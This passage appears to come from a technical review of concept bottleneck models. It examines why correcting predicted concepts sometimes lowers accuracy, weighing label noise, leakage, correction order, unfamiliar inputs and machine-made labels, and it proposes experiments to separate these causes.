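Shin and colleagues found that correcting concepts in sequential and joint CBMs on SkinCon raised the average task error under every policy, including the one that corrects the largest concept errors first. If a poor order had caused the rise, a better policy should have removed it. None of the four concept-loss weights they tried for the joint models helped either. They suspect that the label predictors relied on leaked information and that the 22 concepts contain too little information about malignancy. Error also rose under the same policies in bird classification when the researchers skipped the usual majority vote over concept labels.

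In *Learning to Receive Help*, accuracy followed different patterns in two models corrected in random order on the incomplete bird data. The joint CBM with raw scores started at 68.4%, fell to 56.3% with half the groups corrected and recovered to 65.3% after full correction. The joint CBM with probabilities rose steadily from 59.7% to 76.7%. The raw-score model's starting accuracy varied by about eight points between runs, so the exact size of its drop is uncertain. But both models used the same concepts and random policy, so order does not explain why their patterns differed.

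Order also doesn't explain the rising error of plain CBMs in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, because the error rose under both a random and an uncertainty policy. Together, these results make order unlikely to be the original cause of a fall in accuracy. In the ten-concept example, something else must make the corrections harmful, and order only affects when they are made.

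### What an average over orders hides

A random policy prevents any single order from dominating the result. With enough draws, each point on the curve approaches the average accuracy over all sets of corrected concepts of that size. If the curve dips, corrections at that stage lower accuracy on average, and an unlucky order is not enough to explain the dip.

Accuracy can rise on average across correction orders and still dip in some of them. In the ten-concept model, accuracy dips by five points under some orders and overshoots by five under others, but its average over random orders is a straight line. Galliamov and colleagues report a "monotonic rise" in accuracy averaged over five random draws of concept groups. This is good evidence that corrections help on average, but accuracy may have dipped in some of the draws.

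Averaging over images also hides the answers that a correction makes wrong. If one further correction turns 8% of the answers from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, the curve shows only a two-point rise in accuracy. The mildest additions that Shi and colleagues tried on birds raised accuracy but made almost one in ten of the originally correct answers wrong.

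## The case that the correcting labels are at fault

The explanations so far assume that the values a person writes into the model are correct. In most experiments those values are the data set's labels, which can be wrong. An annotator may have misjudged a photograph, or the label may mean something slightly different from what the network learned to detect. Such labels could lower accuracy even in a model that uses corrections well.

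Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept models and listed the ten data sets that appear most often. Six of the ten, including CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, have concept labels with annotator errors or uncertainty, which is some reason to suspect the labels.

### One answer for every bird of a species

CUB's original concept labels describe individual photographs and are noisy. Under the usual majority vote, if more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label, regardless of what the photograph shows.

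Shin and colleagues give the black tern as an example. Most photographs of this species show black underparts, but a few show white ones. After the vote, every black tern is labeled as having black underparts, so a network that correctly detects white ones is marked wrong. The correction replaces its prediction with a value that is visibly false for that bird. The species prediction may still improve, because the label predictor has learned that black terns have black underparts.

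To test the effect of voting, Shin and colleagues trained and corrected a model with the original labels. Correcting concepts at random or starting with the most uncertain ones did not reduce the error. Correcting the largest concept errors first reduced it, but by less than with voting, and the error began to rise again after about ten concepts. With voting, correcting every concept reduced the error to 0%.

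The choice of labels can therefore determine whether corrections help, but the test doesn't show that mistaken labels were the problem. It changed the training labels as well as the corrections, and it used a label predictor with two layers instead of one. Birds of the same species also differ from each other, so even perfect labels for each photograph would vary within a species.

Shin and colleagues studied that variation separately on synthetic data. They flipped each concept value with probability $d$ and generated the input from the flipped values, so the labels stayed exact. Error rose both before and after correction, and corrections became less effective. A short calculation shows why. By default, their classes come in pairs that differ in only two concepts. If both of those concepts flip, an ideal classifier that knows the true values picks the wrong class of the pair, and if one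 flips, it has to guess. Its error within the pair is

$$d^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2d(1-d)=d,$$

so a flip probability of 10% leaves an error of at least 10% after a person has corrected every concept.

The late rise in error on the bird data is also ambiguous. Correcting the largest errors first starts with the concepts on which the network and the label disagree. Later corrections only move a score from, say, 0.8 to 1. If a typical photograph had about ten disagreements, the corrections that raised the error agreed with the network's predictions, and wrong labels would not explain the rise.

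A clearer case of faulty labels involves hidden body parts. When a photograph doesn't show a bird's wings, researchers commonly set every wing colour to 0, which means "absent", although the right answer is "can't tell". Shin and colleagues used only images for which the network had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. But when hidden parts were set to 0, the error kept rising as they overwrote more concepts, reaching more than seven times its starting level. Missing labels also contributed to the failure of binary replacement in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

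### How species labels can flatter a model

Majority voting can also make corrections look more useful than they would be in practice. After the vote, a bird's concept values depend only on its species. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, enough in principle to tell 200 species apart, so someone who supplies all 112 has practically named the bird. To supply those values from a photograph, the person would have to know the colour of wings that are out of view and ignore any feature that is unusual for the species. They would often have to recognise the species first, which would make the model unnecessary.

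Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM on the original labels for 25 of the bird species, using all 312 attributes. Its accuracy rose from 39.6% without corrections to 70.6% with every concept corrected, well short of the near-perfect accuracy usual with voting on 200 species. Corrections with the original labels did help here, which partly disagrees with the test by Shin and colleagues. But most of the gain came after the tenth correction, as accuracy was 43.6% after one correction and 42.5% after ten. The result comes from a single training run, and the two studies differ in their species, attributes and label predictors.

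### When the network is right more often than the person

Overwriting a concept makes its value more reliable only if the person is right about it more often than the network. A person who is right 80% of the time and overwrites all 112 bird attributes would get about 22 wrong, while the models of Koh and colleagues get about three wrong. If the person starts with the concepts that the network predicts worst, accuracy should rise at first, then fall once they reach concepts that the network predicts better than they do.

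Skirzyński and colleagues tested imperfect correctors on a synthetic task with exact concept labels. A program draws cartoon robots from known body parts, and the model classifies each robot as one of two types. The seven concepts include the shape of the head and whether the robot has antennae or knees. The images are only 32 pixels across, and the plain CBM detects knees no better than chance.

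The new values came from three correctors: the true labels, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model given a larger version of the image. Each could overwrite up to one concept, up to three, or all of them, but only on robots where new values were likely enough to change the prediction. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard error over ten runs.

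| Model | Corrector | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | True labels | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 92.0 ± 0.5 |
| Plain CBM | Simulated expert | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 88.6 ± 0.4 | 86.6 ± 0.5 | 86.0 ± 0.3 |
| Plain CBM | Language model | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.5 | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| CEM | True labels | 84.2 ± 1.3 | 87.8 ± 1.1 | 89.3 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.7 |
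| CEM | Simulated expert | 84.2 ± 1.3 | 85.4 ± 0.9 | 84.5 ± 0.5 | 84.6 ± 0.6 |
| CEM | Language model | 84.2 ± 1.3 | 82.3 ± 0.9 | 81.3 ± 0.6 | 82.1 ± 0.6 |
| Prob-CBM | True labels | 86.8 ± 1.6 | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 88.2 ± 1.1 | 90.2 ± 1.1 |
| Prob-CBM | Simulated expert | 86.8 ± 1.6 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 82.9 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 0.6 |
| Prob-CBM | Language model | 86.8 ± 1.6 | 82.9 ± 1.2 | 80.2 ± 0.4 | 82.3 ± 0.5 |

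With the expert's answers, the plain CBM gained 4.1 points from the first overwrite, then lost 2.0 when the expert could overwrite up to three concepts. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of that loss would be $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.5^2}\approx0.64$, so the loss is about three standard errors. The further loss of 0.6 points is within the noise. With true labels, the same model rose and then stayed level, so the expert's mistakes caused the fall.

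The CEM's small decline with the expert's answers is within the noise. With the language model's answers, Prob-CBM lost 6.6 points by the third overwrite, about four standard errors, and then recovered 2.1 points, just over three standard errors. Mistaken answers can therefore produce either a rise followed by a fall or a dip followed by a partial recovery.

The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but only half the time about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced only its answers on knees with the expert's, the plain CBM's accuracy after one overwrite rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 84.0%. A corrector's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the concepts that the network can't detect.

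Prob-CBM gained little even from true labels, particularly in a second version of the task, where the robot's type depends on only three concepts and 87.5% of robots are of one type. It started at 87.5% accuracy by giving every robot the common type, and stayed there after one correction. Its accuracy was 87.2% after three corrections and 91.6 ± 2.9% after all of them. The plain CBM reached 95.2% after one correction, 96.6% after three and 97.3% after all of them. Prob-CBM corrects a concept by using its "present" or "absent" vector, and training fits these vectors to the model's concept detector. The detector was at chance on two of the three relevant concepts, so the two vectors for each of those concepts were nearly identical, and choosing the right one barely changed what the label predictor received.

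#### Deciding whether to ask

An ideal classifier that accounted for how often a person errs would never lose accuracy by receiving that person's answer, because even an unreliable answer is evidence. Suppose the network assigns a 97% probability to a bird having black wings, and a person who is right 80% of the time says it doesn't. If their mistakes are independent, the odds of black wings fall from about 32 to 1 to about 8 to 1, or an 89% chance. A concept model instead replaces its own prediction with 0.

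Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to decide for each concept whether to use its own prediction or ask a person. A wrong value costs 1 whoever supplies it, and asking costs an extra $\lambda$. To keep the expected cost low, the model should ask only when

$$P(\text{person right})-P(\text{network right})>\lambda.$$

This rule avoids the harm in the bird example, where a person who is 80% accurate overwrites predictions that are nearly always right. The experiments simulate people who are right 100%, 80% and 60% of the time. The rule still has to be learned from examples of human answers, and the model tends to rely on people too much when asking them carries almost no penalty.

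### Real people and noisy training labels

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, collected people's answers instead of simulating them. They asked 89 crowdworkers to describe two bird photographs each, giving probabilities for the possible values in all 28 concept groups. If a photograph hid the bird's back, for instance, the worker could spread the probability over several colours.

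These answers did not reliably help CEMs. Some corrected a wrong species prediction, but others made a right one wrong. Training on uncertain labels reduced the problem but did not remove it. The workers also tended to give too little probability to unlikely values and too much to likely ones. They were not bird experts, and the models usually got about half the photographs wrong, so experts might do better on ordinary images.

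The original CUB annotators could mark their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". In a separate test with those labels, Collins and colleagues found that the intervention curve could change dramatically depending on the probability they assigned to "probably". Labels pooled across a species also gave markedly higher accuracy than labels for individual photographs, which is further evidence that species labels make a model look better than it is.

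Errors can also enter through the training labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped some of the labels before training, then corrected concepts with true values.

| Share of training labels flipped, birds | Accuracy after full correction |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 53.1% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the model was less accurate after full correction than a cleanly trained model was without any corrections (74.3%). The noise had changed the label predictor's weights. For one sparrow, "grey back" had been among the five most influential concepts but now had almost no weight, so correcting it could hardly help. But the noise mainly lowered accuracy at every level of correction. Accuracy without corrections was only 4.0%, so the corrections still helped a great deal.

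When Park and colleagues intervened with a few false concept values, models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy, while those trained on noisy labels lost much more. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a training loss designed for mislabelled concepts generally improves how models respond to corrections, except for Prob-CBM on AwA2.

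### Concept labels from CLIP and language models

Many researchers avoid the cost of human annotation by having a model label the concepts. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises existing methods for generally treating labels from language models as certain. A model's labels may also follow a different definition from a person's. If CLIP applies "pointed feet" differently than a person would, the person's true value may not match how the label predictor learned to use that concept.

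Skirzyński and colleagues examined this on the robots. The first two rows below use the same 12 concepts, one with exact labels and the other with CLIP's. A language model wrote the concepts for one of the other two sets, and CLIP ranked single words for the other. All the corrections use true values.

| Concepts for the CBM | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts, exact training labels | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
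| The same parts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

Accuracy fell with all three kinds of machine-made concepts, by up to 18 points. A further experiment counts against the explanation that the labels and the network define the concepts differently. The researchers replaced the network's predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no, so no concept switched between the two. If the human labels were the problem, accuracy should not have fallen. Averaged over the three correction budgets, it still fell by 7.8 points for the concepts from the language model and 5.2 for the single words, exactly as much as with true labels. For the parts labelled by CLIP, it fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 with true labels, so disagreement over the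 labels may account for the remaining 3.4.

Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage, which any overwrite removes. Unfamiliar values may also lower accuracy, because the models with machine-made concepts use the percentile rule for corrections, unlike the CBM with exact labels.

Machine-made labels gave similar results on real images. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with seven concepts, corrections raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A CBM trained on CLIP's labels started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after two corrections and recovered to 68.8% after all seven. In a single run on the 25 bird species, a CBM with CLIP's labels fell from 84.8% to 83.3% after ten corrections and to 44.5% after all of them.

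### Falls with exact labels

Label errors cannot explain every fall, because accuracy also falls on synthetic data with exact labels, such as the incomplete data of Laguna and colleagues and the robot data. In the version of the robot task with three relevant concepts, an energy-based CBM's accuracy dropped from 86.9 ± 0.6% to 83.4 ± 0.7% after one concept was given its correct label, then rose to 93.7 ± 0.6% after all of them were. Skirzyński and colleagues trace the dip to the model's design. The model predicts the robot's type from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts afterwards, including those that are still wrong.

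Label errors alone also don't easily explain the poor results on chest X-rays, since the same labels helped Laguna and colleagues' retrained network. Kalampalikis and colleagues saw a late drop in accuracy on birds despite majority voting.

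## Tests that separate the explanations

Accuracy could fall because the label predictor receives inputs that differ from its training data, partial corrections break learned correlations, corrections erase leaked information, concepts are corrected in a poor order, or the correcting labels are wrong. Each cause, acting alone, should produce a different pattern.

| Observation | Unfamiliar inputs | Broken correlations | Erased leakage | Order | Faulty labels |
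|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After full correction | Can be low, especially with a nonlinear label predictor | No harm left | Low if concepts are incomplete | Same for every order | Low if the labels are wrong more often than the network |
| Partway through | Growing loss, or a dip with a linear label predictor | Dip | Dip if concepts are complete, lasting fall if not | Differs between orders | Rise, then fall |
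| Label predictor trained on true concepts | No fall at the end | Dip remains or deepens | Fall mostly disappears, but accuracy starts lower | Little change | Fall remains |
| Incomplete instead of complete concepts | Little change | Little change | Larger and more lasting fall | Little change | Little change |
| Group instead of single corrections | Little change per value written | Smaller dip | Little change per value written | Policies may change rank | One mistake can spoil several values |
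| Shifted instead of normal inputs | Smaller fall, or a gain | Deeper dip | Smaller fall without a bypass, weak gains with one | Uncertainty is a poorer guide | Smaller fall, if people can still see the concepts |

A drop in accuracy partway through correction does little to identify the cause, because almost any of the causes can produce one. Training the label predictor on true concepts should fix the problems caused by both unfamiliar inputs and reliance on leakage, so an improvement would not show which of the two was responsible.

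### A low endpoint or a dip

A low endpoint rules out order and broken correlations as its cause, because only true values remain by then, whatever order they arrived in.

The robot task of Skirzyński and colleagues produces both low endpoints and dips. The accuracies below all come from corrections with true values.

| Model and concepts | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based CBM, complete concepts | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
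| Prob-CBM, incomplete concepts | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM, incomplete concepts labelled by CLIP | 83.8% | 66.2% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Prob-CBM, concepts written by a language model | 83.0% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 68.7% |

In the first two rows, accuracy dips and then recovers fully. Broken correlations could cause this, but both models also discard information from the image when someone makes a correction, so a dip doesn't identify the cause. The energy-based CBM with CLIP's labels also dips, but it ends 10.9 points below its start. In the last row, one correction does no harm, and accuracy is lowest at the end. Order and broken correlations can't explain that final loss of 14.3 points.

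The incomplete set also shows how a missing concept affects accuracy after all corrections. It includes only the six foot shapes that occur in training, but 40% of the test robots have other foot shapes. After all corrections, the plain CBM classified 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest correctly. With the complete set, it classified 91% and 93% correctly.

Even so, corrections raised the plain CBM's overall accuracy on the incomplete set because, unlike the plain CBM on the clothing images, it started below the accuracy limit set by the true concepts. On synthetic data, Laguna and colleagues' post-hoc CBM lost accuracy only when the concepts were incomplete, so it may have started above its limit.

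The CEM's results on the unfamiliar feet show that a model can encode information it cannot use. A probe trained on robots with those feet was 99% accurate at telling from the CEM's vectors whether the feet were pointed or flat. Probes trained on robots with familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The bypass contained the missing information, but in a form that a label predictor trained on robots with familiar feet could not use.

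### Training the label predictor on true concepts

The knee X-ray experiments of Koh and colleagues offer a fairly clean comparison. Their independent and sequential models both learn concepts without seeing the label, and their concept errors were almost identical, at 0.529 and 0.527. Before any concepts were corrected, the independent model had a slightly higher label error than the sequential model, 0.435 against 0.418, but after correction its error was lower. Both models received the true values directly, without the percentile rule, so the difference must come from the concept values their label predictors were trained on.

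Joint training can cause corrections to increase a model's error. On the X-rays, corrections reduced the joint model's error when the concept loss had a weight of 1, but slightly increased it when the weight was 0.01. Koh and colleagues found that the concept scores of the model with the lower weight were less well aligned with the true concepts. Their main bird model also used a weight of 0.01, and it was the only bird model that corrections did not improve, according to the caption of their intervention curves.

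Later results mostly agree. The independent model also did much better in Singhi and colleagues' bird experiments, although Laguna and colleagues found similar curves for all three kinds of training. None of these comparisons shows an independent model losing accuracy.

This is evidence against broken correlations as the main cause, since partial corrections should disturb an independent label predictor most.

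Unfamiliar inputs and erased leakage are harder to tell apart. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) argues that sequential training limits leakage, because the concept predictor never learns from the label. If so, unfamiliar inputs are the more likely reason the sequential X-ray model fell behind. But even when the concept predictor is trained without the label, its scores can contain information about other features of an image, and a sequential label predictor can learn to use that information.

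Independent training also has a cost, because its label predictor meets unfamiliar inputs before the corrections instead of after them. In Galliamov and colleagues' experiments with continuous scores, uncorrected accuracy was lower with independent than with joint training on all three data sets:

- 63.9% against 70.8% on birds
- 85.2% against 87.6% on AwA2
- 79.2% against 79.7% on aPY

### Concepts or label predictor

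*Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) compared two joint CBMs on dSprites, a collection of simple drawn shapes. Five yes-or-no concepts describe each drawing's shape, size, rotation and position, and together determine which of eight labels is correct. The two concept predictors had the same architecture, but one label predictor had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and the other had hidden layers of 8 and 4.

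The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the one with the larger label predictor was about 4% more accurate on the labels. Correcting concepts at random made that model more accurate and the one with the smaller label predictor less accurate.

The set-up rules out several explanations. A program generated the concept labels, so they are exact. The concepts are complete, and in this version of the data they are independent, so the true concepts have no correlations to break (although leakage can create correlations between the predicted scores). Correcting concepts in random order makes a poor order an unlikely cause. Both models passed raw scores to the label predictor and used the percentile rule, so a difference in the rule can't explain the result. The remaining explanations are erased leakage and unfamiliar inputs.

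The smaller label predictor may not be the only cause of the lost accuracy, because in joint training the label predictor also shapes the concept scores. A label predictor with few units may leave more of the computation to the concept predictor, which can do it by encoding extra information in the scores. In a separate experiment on tabular data, shrinking either part made the concept scores less pure, and shrinking the concept predictor had the larger effect. To find the cause, researchers could freeze the concept predictor of the model that lost accuracy and train a larger label predictor on its scores.

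Koh and colleagues ran a similar test on the X-rays, using independent and sequential models, in which the label predictor can't influence the concepts. Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a linear one made corrections less effective, although accuracy before correction was similar. This happened even in the independent model, whose label predictor had trained on exactly the values it later received. They could not explain this result. One possibility is that errors in the predicted concepts hid the linear model's poorer fit until corrections removed them.

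A single weight in the label predictor can change how much corrections help. On the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on "has knees" to be zero or positive, although its true value is negative, and training set it to zero. The label predictor therefore ignored knees, which the network can't detect. This raised accuracy before correction but removed most of the benefit of correcting concepts. Correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points with the constraint, compared with about 8 without it.

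### The oracle impurity score

The oracle impurity score, which Galliamov and colleagues used to measure leakage, comes from the same paper as the dSprites comparison. For each pair of concepts, a small network predicts the true value of concept $j$ from the model's representation of concept $i$. The AUROC of that prediction goes into row $i$, column $j$ of a table, $\pi(\hat c,c)$. A second table, $\pi(c,c)$, comes from the same procedure with true values in place of the model's representations. With $k$ concepts, the score is

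$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat c,c)-\pi(c,c)\big\rVert_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that a model has two independent concepts, black wings and a white belly, and predicts both perfectly. If its score for black wings also reveals the belly colour, one entry rises from 0.5 to 1 and the oracle impurity score is 50%.

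Real concepts are often correlated, and subtracting the second table keeps that correlation from counting as impurity. If black crowns usually go with black napes, even a perfect crown score can be used to predict black napes fairly well.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that their metrics can indicate when corrections are safe. On dSprites, the model with the smaller label predictor had a considerably higher score. A CBM that used raw scores also had a considerably higher score than one that used probabilities. The raw-score model was slightly more accurate before corrections, but they significantly reduced its accuracy and raised the other model's. These are only two pairs of models on one data set, and the score has several weaknesses as a general warning.

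The oracle impurity score can miss leakage that is hard to decode. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested it on artificial scores for five concepts, in which each concept's score encoded the values of the other four in tiny differences. The oracle impurity score was 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for concept scores without this code. If a network had decoded the values perfectly, the impurity score would have been about 75%, allowing for the correlations between the concepts.

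The oracle impurity score also covers only labelled concepts. In the four-bit example from the discussion of leakage, each concept score leaks an unlabelled fact but carries no information about the other concept. The impurity score is therefore 0, even though full correction lowers accuracy from 100% to 81.25%.

A high score is not always a danger sign either. Poor concept predictions also raise it, because it counts missing information as well as extra information. It also measures the information in the concept scores whether or not the label predictor uses it. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the bird concepts, the score of an independent CBM rose from 3.8% to 14.3%, even though its label predictor receives only 0s and 1s. IntCEM also has a high score, yet it responds well to corrections.

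For the soft joint CBM on birds, Galliamov and colleagues report an oracle impurity score of 4.69 ± 0.43 and a related score of 66.25 ± 2.31. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published the same four numbers for their artificial scores without the code. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the 4.69 needs checking, and the reported fall in leakage from 4.69 to about 2.0 is uncertain.

The score is probably most useful for comparing two versions of the same model on a complete concept set. No published threshold separates safe corrections from harmful ones.

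### True values, false values and the model's own

One test is to overwrite a model's concepts with true values and, separately, with false ones. If the model uses its concepts, true values should raise accuracy and false values should lower it. If it doesn't use them, accuracy should barely change in either case. If both true and false values lower accuracy, the overwriting itself may be part of the cause.

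*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* compares these responses in a plain CBM, a CEM and its own model, LDCBM. It sorts an image network's filters, which each respond to a visual pattern, into groups that tend to respond together. It then measures how consistently each group serves one concept and how much of the evidence for a concept lies in a single group. The concept integrity score is the geometric mean of these two measures. LDCBM is a plain CBM with an extra training term that makes filters respond more like others in their group and less like those outside it.

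| Model | Integrity, birds | Integrity, AwA2 | Integrity, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.500 | 0.406 | 0.341 |
| CEM | 0.362 | 0.353 | 0.367 |
| LDCBM | 0.617 | 0.439 | 0.403 |

On the bird data set, LDCBM gained more accuracy than the CEM when true concept values replaced the predicted ones, and lost more when false values replaced them all. The paper reports similar patterns on the other two data sets. It attributes the difference to less information bypassing the concepts in LDCBM. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

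The integrity score doesn't consistently predict the response to corrections. LDCBM had the highest score on every data set, but its gain from true values only approached the plain CBM's. On CelebA, the plain CBM had the lowest score of the three. Each curve comes from a single training run, and the paper describes its findings as associations, not causes.

A better control for diagnosing a fall in accuracy is to replace each concept prediction with the model's own rounded answer, as Skirzyński and colleagues did with machine-made concepts. With exactly labelled concepts, every type of model they tested gained more from true values than from its own rounded answers. But rounding erases leaked information and may also create unfamiliar inputs, so this control can't separate those two causes.

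### An experiment to separate all five

The robot generator of Skirzyński and colleagues already lets researchers control most of what such an experiment needs. It sets the rule that links concepts to labels, how often body parts occur together, which concepts have labels and how visible they are. Researchers could cross four choices in training:

- complete or incomplete concepts
- independent or strongly correlated concepts
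- a concept predictor trained with or without the label loss
- a label predictor fitted to true concept values or to predicted scores, with the concept predictor frozen

This gives eight concept predictors, each with two label predictors. Training each one ten times would produce 80 concept predictors and 160 label predictors. Freezing the concept predictor would separate its effects from those of the label predictor, which the dSprites comparison could not do. The concept layer should use raw scores, with true values always encoded as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent".

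Two special edits would separate unfamiliar inputs from erased leakage. Researchers would apply them only to concepts that the network already predicts correctly, so that neither edit supplies a new fact:

- A swap replaces a concept's score with its score for a training image that has the same concept values. The new score is an ordinary one, but it no longer carries leaked information about the test image.
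- A shift moves the score further from zero by a fixed amount, beyond its usual range. The new score is unfamiliar, but it keeps the small differences that carry leaked information.

When researchers swap several scores, they should take them all from the same training image so that the new scores fit together.

The tests would plot each model's accuracy as the number of edited concepts rises from zero to all eligible concepts, with separate curves for swaps and shifts. They would also plot ordinary corrections that use true values, false values, and answers from a simulated person who is right 80% of the time. These corrections should cover both single concepts and whole groups. Each plot should show a curve for each order in which the concepts were edited, as well as the average. A line marking the accuracy of a classifier that is given only the true concepts would show which models must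 lose accuracy by the end.

| Explanation | Where accuracy should fall | What should prevent the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | With shifts, even though leaked information survives | Swaps in place of shifts |
| Broken correlations | Partway through corrections, when concepts are correlated | Independent concepts or group corrections |
| Erased leakage | With swaps, especially after training with the label loss | Shifts in place of swaps |
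| Order | In some orders but not in their average | A different order |
| Faulty labels | With the simulated person's answers | True values |

Repeating the tests on noisy images would provide another check. Correcting every concept should then help most in models without a bypass, while accuracy drops caused by broken correlations should grow because the uncorrected predictions contain more mistakes.

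Several causes may act in the same model. If swaps and shifts both lower accuracy, the size of each loss would roughly indicate how much each cause contributes. For plain CBMs on the robots, ten runs gave standard errors of about half a point, so the experiment could detect differences of around two points. Prob-CBM and the energy-based CBM varied more and would need more runs.

Swaps and shifts need no retraining, so researchers could also try them on existing models for birds or chest X-rays. They would be especially informative for post-hoc CBMs, where the cause of falling accuracy is still unclear and most of the evidence comes from Laguna and colleagues.
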